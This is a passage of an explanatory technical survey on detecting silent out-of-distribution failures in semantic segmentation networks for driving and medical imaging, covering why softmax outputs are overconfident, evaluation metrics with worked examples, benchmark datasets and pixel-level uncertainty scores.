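# Detecting out-of-distribution failures in semantic segmentation with uncertainty measures and segment-level meta classifiers

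## What a segmentation network produces and what counts as a silent failure

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list. A segmentation program turns a street photograph into a map of the same size, with each pixel labelled as road, car, person, sky or another class. Developers of self-driving cars use these maps to locate the drivable surface and whatever stands on it. In medicine, segmentation outlines organs and tumours in scans. The programs are nearly always neural networks, which have many adjustable numbers that developers fit to images people have labelled by hand.

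A segmentation network labels every pixel, whatever the image shows. Chan (2022) points out in *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation* that such a network has no reject option. Because it has no output for "none of these", it gives a sofa lying on a motorway one of the classes on its list. If nothing in the output marks that label as doubtful, the failure is silent, and the driving software or the doctor will treat the label as correct. Most warning systems for such failures use the numbers that the network computes while producing its labels.

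### From an image to a map of labels

Take a street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and a network with 19 classes. For each of the roughly two million pixels the network computes 19 scores, one per class, which the field calls logits. A logit can be any number, and a higher one means a better match between the pixel with its surroundings and what the network learned for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{19}$ at a pixel into probabilities:

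$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

The 19 probabilities each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Suppose only three classes matter at one pixel, with logits of 4 for road, 2 for car and 1 for person. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The pixel's label is the class with the highest probability, here road.

The segmentation map keeps only the most probable class for each pixel and discards the probabilities. A pixel with 0.84 for road and a pixel with 0.35 for road and 0.33 for car are both labeled "road", although the second was nearly a tie. Many of the methods for raising a warning use these discarded probabilities. However, the probabilities are shares among the listed classes, and they must sum to 1 even when the pixel shows none of them. A value of 0.84 for road means only that road scored much higher than the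 other 18 classes, and networks often produce such margins on objects absent from their training data.

Neighbouring pixels with the same predicted class form a segment, which some papers call a component. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for unknown objects on roads, counts eight neighbours per pixel, so two pixels of the same class that touch only at a corner belong to the same segment. Segments are closer than single pixels to what a driver or a doctor cares about, but they match objects only roughly. Two parked cars that overlap in the image merge into one segment, and a lamp post in front of a car can split the car into two.

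### Input that the training data did not cover

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OoD) when it is unlike the training data. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that there is no universally accepted definition, and the term covers two different situations.

In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) formally distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. Training images and their label maps come from a distribution $P$, and the images the network receives later come from a distribution $Q$. Under covariate shift, the images change ($Q_X \neq P_X$) but the list of classes still suffices. Under semantic shift, new categories appear that are not on the list. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives driving at night as an example of covariate shift, because familiar categories look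 different, and a bicycle in front of a system with no bicycle class as an example of semantic shift. The two can occur together, as when a deer crosses a snow-covered road.

The distinction matters because the right response differs. At night, the network should ideally still label cars as cars, and a warning is second best. No correct label exists for the deer, so a warning is the only good outcome. Gao and colleagues also count changes to a single object as covariate shift, such as an unusual car colour or unfamiliar clothing on a pedestrian.

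Medical images undergo covariate shift for less visible reasons. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) list changes in how a hospital acquires its scans and gradual changes in its patient population. Some of these changes go unnoticed within a single institution, so even a network trained on the hospital's own data becomes less reliable over time.

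The boundary of semantic shift is also unclear. A rickshaw could count as an unknown object or as an unusual car. Street lights and rubbish bins appear in the usual training images but belong to none of the evaluated classes, so they are neither known nor new. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* excludes such regions from its scoring, which is sensible for a benchmark but does not help a self-driving car that encounters these objects.

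### Three forms of failure

A segmentation network can give an unknown object a known label. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a then state-of-the-art network labels a tiger "person" with high confidence. This mistake might do little harm, since a car should stop for either. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar failure in medical images, where networks label bright artefacts, such as reflections, as blood vessels. It rates these errors as the most dangerous for clinical use because the network tends to be confident about them.

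A network can also give an object the same label as its surroundings. If it labels a crate on the road as road, the map shows free space and contains no separate segment to inspect. This is the worse case for a car. It can happen even with known classes. People fill far fewer pixels than street does in the training images, and Chan describes how that imbalance can lead a network to ignore a person in favour of "street". *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of networks that outline anatomical structures in CT and MRI scans, reports the same problem. It assigns uncertainty values only to predicted structures, so a structure that the network left out altogether had no value and could not raise an alarm. This happened 75 times with one version of the network and 88 times with another.

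In the remaining form, the network mislabels a known object because conditions have changed. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) reports that networks trained on clear daytime images perform far worse in fog, rain, snow and darkness. *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on 160 lung scans from many institutions. On a scan from a different dataset, it drew one lesion too large and marked two nonexistent ones in the upper lobes. Lesions of this type do occur there, so an inexperienced reader would have little reason to doubt the result.

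The same study plots each scan by the uncertainty that a method assigns to it and by its Dice coefficient, an overlap score from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect outline. It defines silent failures as scans with low uncertainty and a low Dice coefficient. Scans with high uncertainty and a good outline are false alarms.

Studies choose their own thresholds for what counts as a silent failure. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) counts an outline of the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, as failed if its Dice is below 0.82 or if the 95th-percentile distance between the predicted and true boundaries exceeds 2.5 mm. *IMPACT-Seg* sets the threshold at a Dice of 0.7. An outline with a Dice of 0.75 would therefore fail in the first study and pass in the second. There may be good anatomical reasons for the difference, but it makes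 failure counts from different studies rarely directly comparable.

### What a warning is for

In a vehicle, a warning is meant to start what Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) call a fallback policy in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*. Slowing down would be one such policy. In a hospital, the warning sends a case to a person. González and colleagues (2022) note that having people check every automatic outline takes so much time and money that it defeats the point of automation. They propose automatic detection as a first step to pick out suspect cases.

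*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) observes that a more sensitive detector also flags borderline outlines that are clinically acceptable, and that needless corrections can make the results worse overall. Some methods rank regions or cases by risk, but *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that a ranking does not specify how much of an image a reviewer should look at, or what fraction of the errors would then stay unseen.

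### The datasets that recur

Cityscapes is the usual training set for street scenes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was recorded in 50 cities, mostly German, deliberately avoiding heavy rain and snow. The dataset has 5,000 finely labelled images (2,975 for training, 500 for validation, 1,525 for testing) and 30 classes, 19 of which count in the evaluation.

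The unknown objects come from the LostAndFound dataset. For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) filmed 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football, in 13 street settings and labelled 2,104 frames. Their test split has 1,068 frames, whereas Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk count 1,203 test images. Children and bicycles are labelled as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both.

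The Static part of Fishyscapes consists of Cityscapes images with objects such as sheep, sofas and aeroplanes pasted in. Of these images, 30 are public and 1,000 are hidden. The Web part adds new objects from the internet every three months. Another part is a relabelled selection of LostAndFound, without the sequences in which the hazard is a child or a bicycle.

ACDC tests covariate shift. It contains 4,006 images from Switzerland, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow, with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. (A heart-scan challenge has the same abbreviation.)

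### Measuring a warning on a small example

In a hypothetical patch of 2,860 pixels, 20 show a box that has fallen off a lorry. These out-of-distribution (OoD) pixels make up 0.7% of the patch, the same share that Chan and colleagues give for the LostAndFound test data. A detector assigns every pixel an uncertainty score, which takes only three values here to keep the arithmetic short.

| Score | OoD pixels | Ordinary pixels |
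|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 142 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 284 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2,414 |

Suppose the alarm goes off at scores of 0.9 and above. The detector then has 16 true positives (TP), 4 false negatives (FN), 142 false positives (FP) and 2,698 true negatives (TN). Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, the share of OoD pixels that the detector catches, is TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 = 0.80.
- Precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are OoD, is TP / (TP + FP) = 16/158 = 0.10.
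- F1 combines the two as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 32/178 = 0.18. Computed on pixels, it is the same number as the Dice coefficient.
- IoU, intersection over union, is TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 16/162 = 0.10.

IoU is stricter than Dice, so a Dice of 0.7 corresponds to an IoU of 0.54. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the IoU over classes. For the ordinary pixels the IoU is 2,698/2,844 = 0.95, which raises the mean over the two groups to 0.52 and makes a poor alarm look better than it is. In practice researchers average over the 19 Cityscapes classes and use mIoU to grade the label map. They report it next to the warning measures to check that improving the warning has not made the labels worse.

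The other three measures do not require choosing a threshold by hand. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), as the threshold varies. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random OoD pixel scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.94. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it, AUPRC, is 0.09 when the precision at each threshold is weighted by the recall gained there. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. Detecting 19 of the 20 OoD pixels requires a threshold of 0.6, which also flags 426 of the 2,840 ordinary pixels, so FPR95 is 15%.

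If the ordinary part of the patch shrinks to 20 pixels with the same mix of scores (1, 2 and 17), the detector is no better or worse than before.

| Measure | 20 of 40 pixels OoD | 20 of 2,860 pixels OoD |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision at 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| F1 at 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| IoU at 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| FPR95 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

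AUROC does not change with the ratio of OoD to ordinary pixels, because recall is a fraction of the OoD pixels alone and the false positive rate is a fraction of the ordinary pixels alone. The AUROC is 0.94 here even though nine in ten flagged pixels are false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with 20 cases in which reducing the positives from 10 to 5 lowers precision from 0.6 to 0.33 but leaves recall and the false positive rate unchanged. FPR95 is also unaffected by the ratio. On a full two-megapixel image with these proportions, an FPR95 of 0.15 means about 312,000 falsely flagged pixels.

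A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, but its AUPRC equals the share of positives, as Saito and Rehmsmeier show. In the example, that share is 0.007, so an AUPRC of 0.09 is poor in absolute terms but still more than twelve times chance. The AUPRC baseline therefore differs between LostAndFound and the public Fishyscapes images, where 1.3% of pixels are OoD.

Blum and colleagues go further and call ROC-based measures unsuitable for unbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUPRC is not better in general just because positives are rare. Their argument starts from a way of writing precision at a threshold $t$:

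$$\text{precision}(t) = 1 - P(\text{ordinary}) \cdot \frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

AUROC is 1 minus the false positive rate averaged over thresholds set at the positives' scores. AUPRC instead averages the fraction in the formula, whose denominator is small when few pixels score above $t$. AUPRC therefore gives the most weight to false alarms among the highest scores, while AUROC weighs all false alarms equally. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the measure should reward raising the scores of the lowest-scoring positives, no matter how rare positives are.

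An obstacle on the road seems to be that case, which is a reason not to rely on AUPRC alone. Blum and colleagues also report FPR95, and the two work well together because AUPRC reflects how far the strongest alarms can be trusted, while FPR95 gives the false positive rate when 95% of anomalous pixels are detected. Both count pixels, so one large object can outweigh several small ones. Object-level measures avoid this problem.

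Some medical papers also swap which group counts as positive. Gonzalez and colleagues count a scan as a true positive when the method correctly recognises it as familiar, so their false positive rate at 95% is the share of unfamiliar scans that the method fails to flag. In the street-scene papers, the same name refers to the rate of false alarms.

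## Why networks are confident about things they have never seen

A warning based on uncertainty works only if the network's output is less certain on an unknown object than on the road around it, and often it is not. This is partly due to the softmax function, partly to how developers train the networks, and partly to the coarse grid on which the networks compute their scores, and no single fix addresses all three causes.

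### No output for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so if a network lowers the probability that a sofa on the motorway is road, it must raise the probability of car, wall or another listed class. A 19-class network is most uncertain when it gives every class a probability of about 0.05. It could produce that output for the sofa, but nothing in the softmax function makes it do so.

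One comparison gives an idea of how much this constraint matters. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, trained the same pretrained network on Cityscapes with two different decoders, the final part that turns image features into labels. The linear decoder applies softmax at each pixel. The Mask2Former decoder instead proposes a set of masks, which are candidate regions, and gives each mask its own class probabilities, with an extra entry for "no object". The score of class $c$ at a pixel is then

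$$s_c = \sum_n m_n \, p_n(c)$$

Here $m_n$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly mask $n$ covers the pixel, and $p_n(c)$ is that mask's probability for class $c$. The 19 scores at a pixel do not have to sum to 1, because the sum leaves out the "no object" entry and every $m_n$ can be low at once. If no mask covers the sofa, all 19 scores at its pixels stay low.

On street images with unknown objects, the Mask2Former version scored 92.1 on a 100-point scale that combines AUPRC, AUROC and FPR95, while the linear version scored 83.4. On ordinary pixels, Mask2Former's confidence was worse than the linear version's at separating right labels from wrong ones (AUROC 0.88 against 0.92). Kerssies and colleagues suggest that the separate masks explain the gain on unknown objects. That seems plausible, but the two decoders also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

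### Confidence depends on gaps between logits

Dividing the softmax formula through by its largest term gives the top probability as

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.84, and so do logits of −6, −8 and −9, although in the second case every class matches the pixel badly. The overall level of the logits might have indicated that the object is unfamiliar, but softmax removes it.

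Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 widens the gaps between the largest logit and the other two from 2 and 3 to 4 and 6, and raises the top probability to 0.98. A texture that produces large logits therefore gets a confident label even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a formal version of this for networks that use the ReLU function, $\max(0, t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logit of class $k$ is a linear function of the input $x$, $v_k \cdot x + a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed.

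The proof takes an input $x$ and multiplies all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The scaled input moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. With only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on, the gap between the top class $k$ and any other class $j$ is

$$\alpha \,(v_k - v_j) \cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

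This gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same $v$ in any region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and an ordinary trained network seems unlikely to violate it everywhere.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, does not help, because the gap between logits still grows without limit after the division. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks do not behave this way. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, and all the bumps fade to zero far from the data, so the probabilities there are nearly equal.

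The theorem has limited bearing on photographs, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and nobody can scale a photograph up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested how much scaling is needed by scaling up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then forced the scaled noise back into the valid range. On each of four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence.

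An image of a sofa on a motorway is very different from random noise, because most of the scene is normal and so are the sofa's pixel values. The theorem therefore shows that a ReLU network is not guaranteed to have low confidence on unfamiliar input, but it does not predict the confidence for a particular obstacle. It also does not cover vision transformers, a newer type of network that many recent systems use, because some of their operations are not piecewise linear.

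### Pixels that training ignores

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which at each labelled pixel is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss is 0.17 at a probability of 0.84 and 0.02 at 0.98, so training keeps widening the gap between the true class and the others even after the predicted label is right.

Standard training on Cityscapes skips "void" pixels, which belong to rubbish bins and other objects outside the 19 evaluated classes. The loss on these pixels is zero whether the network's top probability is 0.05 or 0.99, so training never corrects the network for labelling these objects confidently.

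An experiment by Hein and colleagues on whole-image classifiers indirectly supports this account. They retrained their networks with added noise images and an extra loss that rewarded equal probabilities on the noise. The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's average top probability before and after retraining.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added to training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
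| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With ordinary training, a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images also accepts 78% of the house numbers. Adding noise images to the training reduced confidence on noise to the minimum possible with ten classes and helped considerably with house numbers, but it did not help with photographs of classrooms or of other objects. Networks can evidently learn to give low-confidence outputs, but only for inputs fairly similar to those for which the loss penalizes confidence. It is unclear how much of the overconfidence on real streets comes from void pixels rather than the other causes.

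### Small objects and their surroundings

Segmentation networks usually compute their scores on a grid much coarser than the image. The linear version built by Kerssies and colleagues cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, computes one set of logits per patch, and interpolates between patches to get logits for each pixel. A Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has 8,192 such patches. A distant box of 12 by 12 pixels fills at most 56% of one patch, with road in the rest. Interpolation then blends that patch's logits with those of its neighbours.

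Shrinking the patches to 8 by 8 pixels raised the score on unknown objects from 84.8 to 88.1. Kerssies and colleagues also found that, in individual images, the smaller patches separated the objects better from their surroundings. This is the most direct evidence that coarse grids make objects harder to detect, although the gain is modest and the finer grid requires more computation.

Context can also make a network confident about an object it has never seen. The network computes the features of a patch from a wide area around it, which normally helps, since a plain grey patch could be road, wall or sky. In the training images, a small grey patch surrounded by road is nearly always road. When a crate is small or has little contrast, the surrounding road can outweigh its few unusual pixels, and the network can label the crate as road with high confidence. Class imbalance adds to this by favouring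 common classes such as "street" over rare ones such as "person".

### Uncertainty at ordinary edges

Even when the output is uncertain, the cause is usually ordinary. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020), in *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, point out that pixel-wise uncertainty maps typically show low confidence mainly at object boundaries. The exact line between pavement and road, for example, is hard for a network to locate, and human labellers also disagree about which pixels belong to each.

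Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, makes the problem concrete. For 19 classes it is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log 19} \sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

and it runs from 0 (one class certain) to 1 (all equal). A kerb pixel with 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement has an entropy of 0.24. A pixel on an unknown object with the probabilities from before (0.84, 0.11 and 0.04) has an entropy of 0.18. Any threshold low enough to catch the object also flags the kerb. Every street image is full of edges and few contain an unknown object, so most of the flagged pixels would be edges.

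### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

The kerb and the unknown object are examples of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred edge or a lesion that two radiologists would outline differently. More training images of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, because the training data contained nothing similar. Suitable training images would reduce it, and it is the kind a system must measure to warn about unknown objects.

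A single softmax output does not show whether a pixel is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. Probabilities of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement could mean that half of all such pixels in the training data were road and half were pavement, or they could be an arbitrary output for something the network was never trained on.

Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, express the gap mathematically. Leaving out a constant, they write the expected novelty of an image $x$ as

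$$EI(x) = E(x) + I(x), \qquad I(x) = -\log p(x)$$

where $E(x)$ is now the unscaled entropy of the labels given the image, and $I(x)$ is the rarity of the image itself. Softmax estimates only the label probabilities, so it gives access to $E(x)$ and provides no estimate of $I(x)$. Estimating $I(x)$ directly is very hard for data with millions of dimensions.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless defend entropy as an anomaly measure. For a single label, $E(x)$ cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, and $I(x)$ would normally be much larger. But a segmentation network labels every pixel, so the entropies add up over the image and become a substantial part of the total. The argument also assumes that the probability of the images does not vary greatly, which they say needs critical evaluation. This assumption is weakest for out-of-distribution images, which are rare by definition.

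Several predictions for the same image can separate the two kinds, at least in principle. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and an ensemble runs several different networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* uses the mutual information between the runs, which for two classes is

$$MI = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability from run $t$, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $T$ runs, and $H$ is the entropy. If two runs both give 0.5, the average is also 0.5. The average and each run have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. Both runs show the pixel as ambiguous. If one run gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each run has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal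 Segmentation* applies the same formula to three different segmentation programs instead of repeated runs of one.

Mutual information is also 0 when every run gives the same wrong label with full confidence. This can easily happen when networks share training data and blind spots. Adding runs does not necessarily make confidence match accuracy either. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested ensembles on Cityscapes images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, and found that ensembling improved the label maps but did not reliably correct the confidence.

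### Confident errors on real images

For street scenes, Oberdiek and colleagues took a network trained on Cityscapes, where it reached an mIoU of 83.5% on the test images. They ran it on about 2,100 images from A2D2, a German dataset that also covers motorways and countryside, including every image with a tractor, a class that Cityscapes lacks. A second model, trained only on familiar data, estimated the quality of each segment from its shape and the spread of its softmax probabilities.

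Among tractors of at least 128 by 128 pixels, 77.3% made up at least half of a segment that the second model rated as poor. The other 22.7% were missed, but most of these stood in fields beside the road or were largely hidden behind other vehicles, which makes the misses less worrying. However, the size limit excluded small and distant objects, which are probably harder to detect.

The results on medical scans are worse. González and colleagues trained a network to outline lung lesions on 160 CT scans, then gave it scans that differed from those in several ways. They used the average top softmax probability as the network's confidence in a scan, and set the threshold to accept 95% of the training scans. The table also includes two networks they trained on MRI scans.

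| Unfamiliar scans | Accepted as familiar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT from two other datasets | 84% | 0.61 |
| Lung CT with artificial image faults | 94% | 0.55 |
| Lung CT from one hospital, Covid-19 | 42% | 0.86 |
| Lung CT from the same hospital, mostly other lung diseases | 62% | 0.87 |
| CT of the spleen | 85% | 0.89 |
| CT of the colon | 81% | 0.89 |
| Hippocampus MRI from other datasets | 0% | 1.00 |
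| Prostate MRI from other datasets | 82% | 0.74 |

A lung network has no sensible output for a spleen scan, yet 85% of the spleen scans passed its confidence threshold. The network tended to be less confident on them than on familiar test scans (AUROC 0.89), but the threshold, which was set on the training scans, was too lenient to reject most of them. Within the hospital data, the network produced markedly worse outlines for patients without Covid-19, yet the threshold accepted their scans more often than those of patients with Covid-19.

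Monte Carlo dropout did little better on the lung scans from other datasets and accepted 79% of them. In their earlier study, Gonzalez and colleagues also found a mean Dice of 0.58 for the outlines on the scans that softmax confidence had accepted. This is just below 0.6, which the later study treats as the minimum for a usable outline.

Softmax confidence does not always fail. With the hippocampus network, it caught every scan from the other datasets. González and colleagues suggest that MRI datasets are easier to tell apart because their brightness values and fields of view vary so much, but softmax confidence missed 82% with the prostate network, which was also on MRI. It would have been hard to predict which of the two networks had usable confidence.

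Retinal images are another favourable case. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* tested a blood vessel segmentation network on two new datasets without retraining it. The Dice coefficient fell by 6.5 points, but the uncertainty still separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUROC above 0.83. Vessels are thin, so many errors lie at their edges, where uncertainty tends to be high anyway. High uncertainty at edges does not help detect a false lesion in the middle of a lung.

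Good average figures can hide these failures. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), a study of surgical images, notes that medical uncertainty estimates can match the error rate overall and still fail on individual cases. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) reports that a U-Net, the standard architecture in medical imaging, made overconfident predictions on one part of brain tumours.

### Whether larger pretrained networks solve the problem

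Much of this evidence comes from networks with fairly little pretraining. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge and varied collection of images. There is good evidence that such networks have fewer blind spots. Kerssies and colleagues compared two networks of the same small size, one pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection and the other, DINOv2, on a much larger set of unlabeled images. The ImageNet network scored 47.6 on unknown objects, and DINOv2 scored 70.6.

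Larger versions of DINOv2 raised it to 81.4 and then 84.8, but the largest reached only 83.4, even though it produced the most accurate label maps of the four. Additional labelled data did not help either. Vu et al. (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, report that teams with more freedom in choosing training datasets did not get better results.

Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) later got less encouraging results in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models*. They tested InternImage, another large pretrained network, on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 street images with unusual objects. Their method groups similar pixels and flags the groups with low logits, without any training on unknown objects. The version of InternImage with 128 million parameters had an FPR95 of 70%, and the version with 256 million had 62%. The method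 is deliberately simple, and the best specialised method in their comparison had an FPR95 of 2%, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on raw outputs than against pretraining.

In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) kept the Mask2Former decoder fixed and compared DINOv2 with two older networks as the pretrained part. They trained on either real or simulated street scenes and tested on both. No network was clearly best, and for all three the quality of the uncertainty estimates collapsed when the dataset changed. Smith and Ferrie had difficulty training DINOv2, so the study is weak evidence against that model, but it does show that swapping in a foundation model is not enough by itself to prevent this collapse.

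Strong pretraining can leave less uncertainty to use for detecting failures. In *CW-BASS v2*, Tarubinga (2026) measured the confidence of a DINOv2 network on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Confidence was 0.95 or higher for 98% of the pixels, compared with 53% for a partly trained older network. This confidence was mostly justified, since the average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for the DINOv2 network (0.007 against 0.024). But on the few pixels where its confidence was below 0.95, the DINOv2 network was markedly overconfident.

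On ADE20K, a harder dataset with many more classes, only 89% of the pixels with a confidence of at least 0.95 had the right label. On the training images, the figure was 98%, so a developer who checked only those images would have missed most of the errors. The network made these confident errors on the kind of data it was trained for, without needing an unknown object to cause them.

Foundation models without a fixed class list may be more useful here. SAM 2 outlines whatever region a user points to without having to name it. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) finds that SAM 2's confidence carries valuable information about unknown objects, without any training on examples of them. An unknown object has no name or usual position to use as a prompt, so the method prompts SAM 2 to outline the road instead.

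## Choosing an uncertainty score for each pixel

To get warnings from a trained segmentation network, a developer has to choose a score that gives each pixel a number, which should be high on unknown objects and low everywhere else. The score can come from the class probabilities, the logits behind them, the network's internal features, or several runs on the same image. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts existing methods by whether they retrain the network and whether they train on outlier images, which show objects outside the known classes. Most of the scores below require neither, so they are easy to try. In every formula, a higher value means a more suspicious pixel.

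### Scores from the class probabilities

Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the highest and second-highest class probabilities at a pixel. Two simple scores are

$$u_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - p_{(1)}, \qquad u_{\text{margin}} = 1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}$$

The first score uses only the maximum softmax probability. The second measures dispersion using the probability margin, which is the gap between the top two classes. This score is 0 when one class is certain and 1 when the top two tie at 0.5. Normalised entropy, defined above, uses all the probabilities.

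For a pixel with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the softmax score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 and the margin-based dispersion is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.70. The entropy terms $-p \log p$ are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, which add up to 0.898. Dividing by log 3, or 1.099, gives a normalized entropy of 0.82.

The scores can rank the uncertainty of two pixels differently. Compared with the original pixel, one with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same softmax score (0.40), a lower margin-based dispersion (0.60) and a higher entropy (0.86). This is because the margin-based score is sensitive to near-ties between two classes, while entropy increases as probability spreads over many. Entropy also depends on the number of classes. In a 19-class network where the other 16 probabilities are close to zero, the original pixel has an entropy of only 0.30, so a threshold chosen for one class list does not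 carry over to another of a different length.

All three scores require almost no extra computation, because the network already outputs the probabilities. Their typical errors are false alarms along ordinary edges and missed objects that produce a large gap between logits.

The uncertainty score that is best at finding ordinary mistakes may not be the best at finding unknown objects. Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, tested scores on both. On Cityscapes, they discarded pixels from most to least uncertain and compared the remaining error with that of a perfect ordering. The gap was 0.028 for maximum softmax and 0.064 for entropy, so maximum softmax was better at finding ordinary mistakes. Entropy was better at finding the unknown objects in LostAndFound, with an AUPRC of 52% against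 30% for maximum softmax.

Those two LostAndFound figures may come from different networks, since one was a public benchmark entry and the other was Maag and Riedlinger's own run. But Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, list both scores for ResNet-101 networks and find the same order on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, 13.9% for entropy against 6.0%. (Many of these papers report average precision, or AP, which is the step-by-step estimate of AUPRC used in the worked example above.)

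### Scores from the logits

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Two scores keep it:

$$u_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k z_k, \qquad u_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 4.0, 3.3 and 2.2 give roughly the probabilities of the pixel above, with a maximum-logit score of −4.0 and an energy of −4.5. Subtracting 6 from every logit leaves the probabilities and all three probability scores unchanged, but raises the maximum-logit score to 2.0 and the energy to 1.5. The maximum-logit score and the energy can therefore detect unknown objects that entropy misses, if those objects match every class badly.

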